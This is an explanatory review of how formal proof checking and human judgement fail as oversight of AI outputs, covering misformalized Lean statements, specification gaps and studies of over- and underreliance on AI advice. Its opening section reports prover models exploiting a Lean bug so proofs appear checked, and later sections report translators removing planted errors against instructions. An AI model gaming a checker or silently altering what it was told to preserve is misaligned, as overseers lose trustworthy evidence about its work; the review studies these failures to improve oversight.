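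The check has also failed in practice. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in a search command could make a proof appear to succeed even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, and they expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. A file can also contain an axiom that assumes the theorem, or the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. To guard against this, an overseer can list the axioms a theorem depends on and recheck the proof with Comparator, a tool that allows only a conservative set of axioms.

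A report can claim more than the proof checker verified, as a case from December 2026 shows. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture holds that a smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must be the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), OpenAI released six papers on the conjecture, along with a Lean proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute it. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, a stronger result than the theorem Lean checked.

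### Two wrong versions of one theorem

A misformalization is a formal statement that does not express what the original problem meant. Consider the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. If K is the set and f the function, the conclusion is

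∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

In words, there is a point x in K where f is at least as large as at every point y in K.

Suppose the translator leaves out "nonempty". The statement is then false, because the empty set is compact but contains no point x at which a function could reach a maximum. No prover can prove it, and a good one will prove its negation. Either a failed proof attempt or an apparent disproof of a textbook theorem gives the overseer a reason to recheck the statement.

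Now suppose the translator keeps "nonempty" but swaps the quantifiers:

∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

For every y there is now some x with f(x) ≥ f(y), and choosing x = y always works. The proof takes one line and uses neither continuity nor compactness. The same conclusion holds for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, although that function has no maximum there. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the overseer cannot tell from its output that the theorem is trivial.

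Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, because any conclusion follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such a case in CombiBench, another test collection. Lean's conventions also cause errors. With natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so the rule (a − b) + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. Lean also sets 2/0 to 0, so a translator who forgets to exclude a zero divisor gets no error message.

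### How often formal statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues scanned five collections of Lean problems, in 13 versions, for patterns such as division without a guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. Among 10,318 problems they found 4,833 warnings and 398 defects that Lean could confirm, for example with a counterexample. Neither count gives an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions, one problem can trigger several warnings, and such a scan misses most errors of meaning. Half of the confirmed defects were axioms in ProverBench that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 confirmed defects among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its problems had one.

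Such defects can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 problems with confirmed defects, none of which were provable as written. Two provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

*Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that its contributors have fixed.

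| Type of error | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to | 9 |
| Semantic | "All coefficients are odd" includes the zeros beyond a polynomial's highest power, so no polynomial qualifies | 103 |
| Misrepresentation | The translation omits a condition that the source states | 140 |
| Implicit convention | The source means "for all sufficiently large N" but leaves this unsaid | 23 |
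| Reporting | A later source changes "at most" to "exactly" | 15 |
| Mathematical | The source itself contains a mathematical error | 1 |

In the first three types, which make up 87% of the cases, the source was accurate and explicit, so the error came entirely from the translation. But these are the errors that somebody noticed, so subtle ones may be under-represented.

An audit of the 100 test statements found 14 that were unfaithful, which the paper treats as a minimum. Seven had changed slightly but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker ones could give a prover credit for an easier theorem. The rate may be higher for research problems, because 43 of the 100 statements were sanity checks and basic facts about definitions, and contributors had already proved nearly all statements of those kinds.

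Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, detect some misformalizations without a correct translation to compare against. Their method works on problems with exactly one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. In one problem, children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The translating model left out the 4 candies each and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted a proof for 3 and another for 6.

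They applied this to three open models' translations of problems from a pool of 626, giving the provers eight candidate answers for each statement. The provers proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two for 5.4%, so about 12% of the statements with an accepted proof were certainly wrong. For translations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the detector flagged 1.8% of the problems. True error rates must be higher, because the detector misses wrong statements that allow only one answer or none, and those for which the provers fail to prove a second answer.

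Lin and colleagues also showed 225 flagged statements to two AI judges. Both judges called 17 of them faithful, then changed their verdicts when told that two answers had passed. The change proves little, because models readily follow such hints. But two passing answers show that a statement is wrong whatever the judges say, so the first verdicts show that a model comparing the two texts can approve a wrong statement.

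### When the translator corrects the argument

An overseer may want to know whether a theorem is true, or whether a particular argument for it is sound. If a translator repairs errors in the argument while converting it to Lean, a successful check still shows that the theorem is true, as long as the translator doesn't change the theorem. It doesn't show that the original argument is sound, because Lean checked the repaired version.

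*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a university linear algebra course. The tool it describes translates a student's proof into Lean step by step, checks it, and reports the result in ordinary language. Experts examined the translations of 137 proofs from 23 study sessions and found that 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (18.8%) were translated unfaithfully. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose, so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean could not compile the faithful translation. Although the model had been instructed to preserve errors, it revised the translation until it compiled, which removed the student's error.

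The translator rendered about 2 in 100 steps unfaithfully when the proofs were correct, but about 19 in 100 when the steps were incorrect, which are the ones the check is supposed to catch. Testing it only on correct proofs would therefore underestimate how often it mistranslates incorrect steps.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) planted errors in mathematics problems and their proofs by making 2,637 small edits, which changed a number or symbol or deleted a justification. They then asked seven models to translate the results into Lean 4. When the edit changed a number or symbol within a proof, five of the models kept the change in an average of 6.3% of the translations where the researchers could tell. The other two models, which were built for translating proofs, kept it in 41.8% and 26.1%. In one case, the edited proof contained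 the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², and the better of these two models changed it back to 2².

Suppose an overseer has 100 proofs, 20 of which contain an error, and the translator silently repairs 18 of the 20. If all the sound proofs pass, Lean accepts 98 proofs, of which 18 (about 18%) were faulty as written. Without the check, 20% would have been faulty, so the overseer has gained almost nothing, even though the kernel is perfectly reliable.

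The prompts in this experiment asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repairing errors. Gui and colleagues suggest that instructing or training models to preserve errors might help, but in LeanSide, instructing them to do so was not enough.

Even with faithful translations, a strong prover can bypass a mistake. If an argument derives b from a and then c from b, the prover may prove c from a in another way, which does not show that either original step is valid. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a proof into small steps and uses Lean's verdict on a step only if its translation scores well for faithfulness. The score is √(P × C) × H, where P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, C does the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall rating. A translation that loses half the assumptions but is otherwise perfect scores √0.5, or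 about 0.71.

On 350 olympiad problems, FaithSieve correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of proofs. The same model without Lean did so in 72.3%. Some of the gain may come from splitting up the proof rather than from checking it in Lean. An AI model assigns the faithfulness scores, so the method still depends on an unreliable judge for that step.

A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the prover may have failed to find a proof. LeanSide wrongly rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. These errors add up over a whole proof, and LeanSide reported an error in 11 of the 56 entirely correct proofs.

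### Local smoothing and other results of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how waves focus. A wave may focus very sharply for an instant, but it focuses much less sharply at a typical moment. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and later published both.

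Because Lean checked the proof, a mathematician who distrusts AI reasoning can ignore how the model found it and needs only to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express Sogge's conjecture. If the Lean version corrected a small error in the written proof without any note of the change, the theorem would remain true. Mathematicians still need the written proof to understand why the theorem is true.

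AI can now produce formal statements faster than people can read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released a broad range of other results from an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

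The task is easier if someone else wrote the statement before the proof existed, because nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. When OpenAI announced that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, Scientific American reported that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". This is a fair description of the kernel's work. The choice of theorem has separate support, because OpenAI used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as notation. That statement covers fluids under an external force, which account for two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. Statements in the collection also served to confirm solutions to two other famous problems, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem.

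### Programs that meet the wrong requirement

A proof can also show that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it is supposed to do. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in increasing order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the specification leaves out how long the program may take and whether it may copy the data elsewhere.

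Engineers knew of this problem long before language models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, the verified core of an operating system, whose developers had to revise its specification repeatedly to match the behaviour they intended. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems for coordinating several computers, found 16 bugs, and traced them to false assumptions about the specification, the verification tools or the unverified code around the verified part.

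The benchmark *Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write verified code. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores the program, the specification and the proof separately. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a correct program for 61.4% of tasks, a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for 51.0%, and a valid proof for 3.6%. Current models are much better than o4-mini at writing proofs.

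*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) supplies more than 12,000 specifications, and for each one a model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with strong automated proof tools, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The paper also reports that success at proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Because the benchmark supplies the specifications, these figures don't measure whether a model, or the person instructing it, would have specified the right thing. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk will come from specifications.

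### Checking answers against a written policy

Some companies already sell checks of this kind for ordinary chatbots. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, translate a policy document into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same logical form. A solver, a program that does exact logical deduction, then compares them with the rules. The check can show that the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or holds only under further conditions. If the models' translations differ in meaning, the system reports that the translation is ambiguous.

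Suppose the policy grants parental leave to employees with more than 12 months of service. An employee says they joined "about a year ago", and the chatbot tells them they qualify. The solver confirms the answer if the translation records 13 months and rejects it if the translation records 12, and its deduction is valid either way. The translation can also misstate the policy, for example by changing "more than 12" to "at least 12", and then the system will make the same mistake for everyone with exactly 12 months of service.

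Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but an overseer would also need to know how the errors divide between right and wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. A check with 99% accuracy makes 10 mistakes. If all 10 are approvals of wrong answers, the check misses a fifth of the chatbot's 50 errors. LeanSide, a different system for a different task, provides independent evidence that such lopsided errors occur. Its translations were far less faithful for incorrect steps than for correct ones.

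### Checking the specification

The most direct remedy is for a person to read the formal statement, which is often much shorter than the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main theorems by name, so a reviewer can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But a statement's meaning also depends on the definitions it uses. For *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) translated most of a textbook into Lean, and one early lemma depends on 79 other definitions and results. Experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems that AI agents had drafted.

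One of the agents' errors concerned a rule of logic that leads from a claim about y to the same claim about everything. The rule is valid only if nothing has been assumed about y. The agent omitted this condition, which the textbook gives at the end of a long definition. Without it, someone could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the faulty definition because a definition needs no proof. The problem surfaced only when the agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, and a human expert then traced the failure to the definition.

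Translating the formal statement back into ordinary language makes it readable for people who don't know Lean. The model that translates it must not see the original text, or it may repeat what the author meant instead of what the formal statement means. LeanSide follows this rule. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of faithful translations but missed 17% of unfaithful ones. The researchers had asked them about the translations, and students working alone might check less carefully.

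Tests can catch errors that a reader overlooks. For the theorem about maxima, a reviewer can write "attains its maximum" as a separate definition and test it on f(x) = x for x strictly between 0 and 1. A correct definition gives "no", but the version with swapped quantifiers gives "yes". Similarly, testing the faulty definition of odd coefficients on the polynomial x + 1 would have exposed the error. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements of this kind, and 98% of them have proofs. Its maintainers also run AI provers on the whole collection, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often reveals a bad statement.

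A machine-checked proof can be hard to interpret. The AI system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe as weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the formal statement had an unintended extra assumption, but that the proof did not use it. Both accounts could be right if the problem's informal wording was already too weak.

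Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, automatically generate tests from statements that should follow from the original theorem and others that should imply it. On 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, their method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations, compared with 63.3% for an AI judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. If these rates held for 1,000 statements of which 140 were unfaithful, the method would catch about 125 unfaithful statements, miss 15 and wrongly flag 26 faithful ones. About 1.8% of the statements that passed would be unfaithful. Real performance may be worse, because the benchmark covers the same four common types of error that the method targets.

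The definition of faithfulness is also weak because it counts two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove each from the other, which is true of any two theorems that Lean can prove. The real theorem about maxima and its trivial version therefore count as equivalent. The method can still work because each proof attempt is limited to 30 seconds, which is usually too short to prove a hard theorem from scratch, but the test would be less informative with a stronger prover.

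When several people or models formalize the same problem independently, proving their theorems equivalent doesn't help if each theorem is provable on its own, because any two provable theorems are equivalent. A better test compares the definitions, for example by checking whether both versions of "attains its maximum" agree for every function and every set. For software, it can compare which outputs two specifications allow for each input. Disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may share a misreading.

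An AI model can also help people decide which statements to read first. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. This is useful if experts have time to examine about four warnings for each real error.

### Which requirements can be formalized

A proof can replace other forms of oversight only where people can state in advance exactly which outputs are acceptable. This is often possible for computer chips, since the designer can define the correct output of an arithmetic circuit for every input. Guo and colleagues list hardware among the established uses of formal verification. Engineers can also write precise requirements for encryption software, compilers, railway signals and file-access rules.

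Tax and benefit rules are partly suited to machine-checked proof, because many consist of thresholds, dates and formulas. Software can prove that a calculation follows the rules for a given income, but someone has to decide whether a payment counts as income. In law, a filing deadline can be formalized, but a court has to decide whether someone took "reasonable care". Guo and colleagues cite research on formal reasoning about tax, law and clinical decisions, but note that this research has focused mainly on making the technology work.

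A hospital can formalize a maximum dose or a forbidden combination of drugs, but not the requirement that a diagnosis be right. Even the dose rule depends on facts about the patient. If a patient's record says 70 kilograms but the patient weighs 50, a proof that the dose is safe at 70 kilograms gives no protection.

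## Experiments on how people judge fluent AI answers

A person usually has to decide whether to accept an AI system's answers, such as a diagnosis or a travel plan, because no proof checker can confirm that they are right. Judging them is hard because AI systems write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers study how well people do this by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

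### Two errors that an average can hide

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means doing neither. A person's average accuracy when working with an AI does not show which of these is happening.

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 questions right, and an AI gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 questions, only the AI on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on the last 10. The person then sees the AI's answers and may change their own. The table shows three such people who reach the same final score in different ways.

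| Person | Switches to the AI's right answer (of 20) | Keeps their own right answer (of 10) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Makes both errors | 15 | 5 | 80% |
| Switches reluctantly | 10 | 10 | 80% |

Appropriate reliance on every question would give 90%. A warning about AI errors might help the person who accepts every answer, but it could lead the reluctant person to do worse.

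*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors among 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing answers with citations from CORA, a system that searches medical texts before it answers. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

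In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched in 110 of them (64%). In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the correct diagnosis in 31 (65%). The physicians therefore made 61 errors of underreliance and 17 of overreliance. The same counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying all its answers. Underreliance caused more errors here because CORA was right so often, though dropping a correct diagnosis may do more harm than keeping a wrong one.

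### Trials with physicians

Long before language models, psychologists studied a similar problem called automation bias, first described in aviation, where people accepted automated recommendations and disregarded information that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

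Physicians are also vulnerable to faulty advice from language models, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

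About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

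Other trials suggest underreliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. Physicians with GPT-4 may have rejected good advice or asked the model less effective questions than the researchers did.

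Later trials had better results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2025 trial found that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

The benefit also depends on what the person already knows. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' diagnoses. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. These findings and the mammogram results suggest that the people who benefit most from correct answers may also be the least able to recognise wrong ones.

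### Length, explanations and citations

People often judge longer answers to be more reliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed answers from three models to 301 people and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects, and others were trivia.

The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. People who read the models' normal explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own internal confidence scored 75% to 78%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it was missing from the explanations.

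Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words, enough to state the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in longer explanations, but their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers did not improve. Discrimination was 54% for the long version and 57% for the shortest.

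People were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The size of this error is hard to generalise because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, the two models in that part of the study, answered only 55% and 50% of the questions correctly. Even someone with good judgement would be overconfident about such a set if they were used to a model's performance on ordinary questions. This problem does not affect the comparison between long and short explanations, because the researchers used the same questions for each length.

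An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked factual claims using either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. The people using ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations made them less accurate.

Explanations seem to help more when the reader can check them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description.

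The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI, and by 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis alone. The ranked list gave no detectable benefit, and it made people follow wrong advice more often. When both the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80% of radiologists with the list still gave that diagnosis, even though the list included alternatives, compared with about 30% in the other two AI groups.

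Part of the benefit from step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant. This comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI advice could make a difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the explanation itself.

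Citations produce a similar pattern. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, regardless of whether they agreed with it. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians who thought the sources supported the answer switched 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who saw no support. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, those who saw support abandoned their right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw none.

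The researchers did not randomize whether the citations seemed supportive, so other features of the questions may explain some of this difference. For example, a plausible wrong answer is likely to be easier to believe and easier to find apparent support for. Still, a real source does little to protect readers who wrongly think it supports the AI's answer.

### Predicting where a model will fail

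Nobody can check every answer, so people also rely on a general idea of what the AI does well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from performance on one question to another. They found that people generalise in consistent ways that do not match how language models perform. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made them trust it on questions it got wrong.

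This way of generalising works better when judging people than when judging models. Someone who can multiply two four-digit numbers in their head can probably also handle a few nested operations. Qwen3.5-397B immediately answered most such multiplications correctly but failed most of the nested problems.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues tested how people's beliefs about a chatbot's ability affect their choices. They gave each of 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another AI. After each question, they rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot.

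Whether people accepted the chatbot's answer was more closely related to these difficulty ratings than to whether the answer was right. The odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about one-sixth as high when perceived difficulty was one standard deviation higher, and about three times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was right. However, participants rated difficulty after choosing an answer, so some may have been justifying their choice.

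Whether the chatbot's first answer was right had no detectable effect on participants' later agreement with it. This is weak evidence against the idea that early successes build trust, because participants were not told whether an answer had been right.

People also misjudge their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. In another experiment, people who solved logic problems with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a baseline for people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. An overseer therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to judge how well they use the AI.

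### Friendliness and clarifying questions

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how people treat its answers. About half of the 199 participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one that gave the same answers with praise, emotional language and emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9). Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer.

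Whether participants checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who had more trust in chatbots checked less. Neither habit uses limited time well, because people who check everything spend effort on right answers and those who check nothing miss all the wrong ones.

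Another experiment gave a different result for warmth. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve an expert-recommended budget for risks in a fictional flood-barrier project. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it.

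When the assistant did not tailor its arguments to the participant's background, a warm style made it less persuasive. The warm assistant lowered participants' confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral one. Warmth had no detectable effect on their decisions about the budget. The scenario had no right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than overreliance. Together, the two studies suggest that warmth has no simple effect, and that an AI can change many people's decisions without being warm.

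Chatbots also increasingly ask questions before they answer, which may make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip, each with a list of fixed requirements. In two of the three tasks, the chatbot's answer broke one of the requirements. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences.

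Participants who had answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the task that a question had covered. For example, a participant might ask for someone to install the lock, and the chatbot might arrange this but miss the one-week deadline. Seeing their stated preference met seems to make people less likely to check a related requirement.

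Many people also use chatbots provided by a bank, hospital or employer. The organization's name could make users less careful, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) concludes that researchers have not yet shown this. Most of the experiments it reviews record only whether people used an answer, not whether they doubted it or checked it and missed the error.

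### Warnings, uncertainty and sources

A general warning that the AI can make mistakes is the easiest remedy, but one of the weakest. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a warning had no effect on how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment they describe, a remedy focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but no less influenced by particular false claims.

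More specific information works better. Blanchard and colleagues report that people found more errors in three kinds of task when the researchers told them where the AI tended to fail. But someone has to know this first, and nobody knows where most heuristics in language models tend to fail.

A model can also state how sure it is of each answer. Steyvers and colleagues prepared versions of each explanation that began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. When they examined only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but people's own multiple-choice answers were no more accurate.

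The likely reason is that participants knew too little to find a better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A statement of uncertainty may therefore be more useful to someone who can decline to answer or ask an expert, which these participants could not do.

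Blanchard and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources and visible inconsistencies in the AI's response each reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But sources can also make people less likely to ask follow-up questions, as Zheng and colleagues note. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, on medical questions, web searches reduced blind agreement with an AI, but according to Yazan and colleagues, accuracy was still lower than for people who had no AI.

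In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not tend to be. This comparison is unfair to web search, because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong answers from misleading search results. People also chose their own sources, so those who asked a second AI may have differed in other ways.

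### Making people think, and making checks cheaper

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a task before they can see or accept the AI's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which this approach reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

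Ghosh and colleagues tested a lighter version with 214 people doing writing tasks. The AI wrote a plan and a draft, and participants decided whether the result was ready to use. One group first answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But people rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so an overseer who chose a remedy by asking users would probably have chosen the less effective one.

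Forcing people to think can also lead them to reject correct answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, note this risk in earlier research and suggest intervening only when someone shows signs of overreliance. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people using a chatbot with planted errors. People who overrelied often skipped the task description and copied whole sections of the chatbot's text. Some doubted a false claim and asked about it, but still accepted it. These patterns are correlations, and nobody has yet shown that an intervention based on them would help.

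Another approach is to make answers easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations reduced overreliance in maze tasks when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Similarly, being given the factor 11 makes it easy to check that 341 is not prime. A long medical explanation may not make checking easier if each sentence has to be verified separately.

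A remedy has also worked in a randomized trial with physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated much of the Pakistani trial's design, using 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both based on the average judgement of three language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

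The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also depends on the three models detecting the error. The researchers wrote these errors deliberately, and they may be easier for the models to detect than mistakes the models would make themselves. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green, and the physician will have even more reason to accept the wrong answer.

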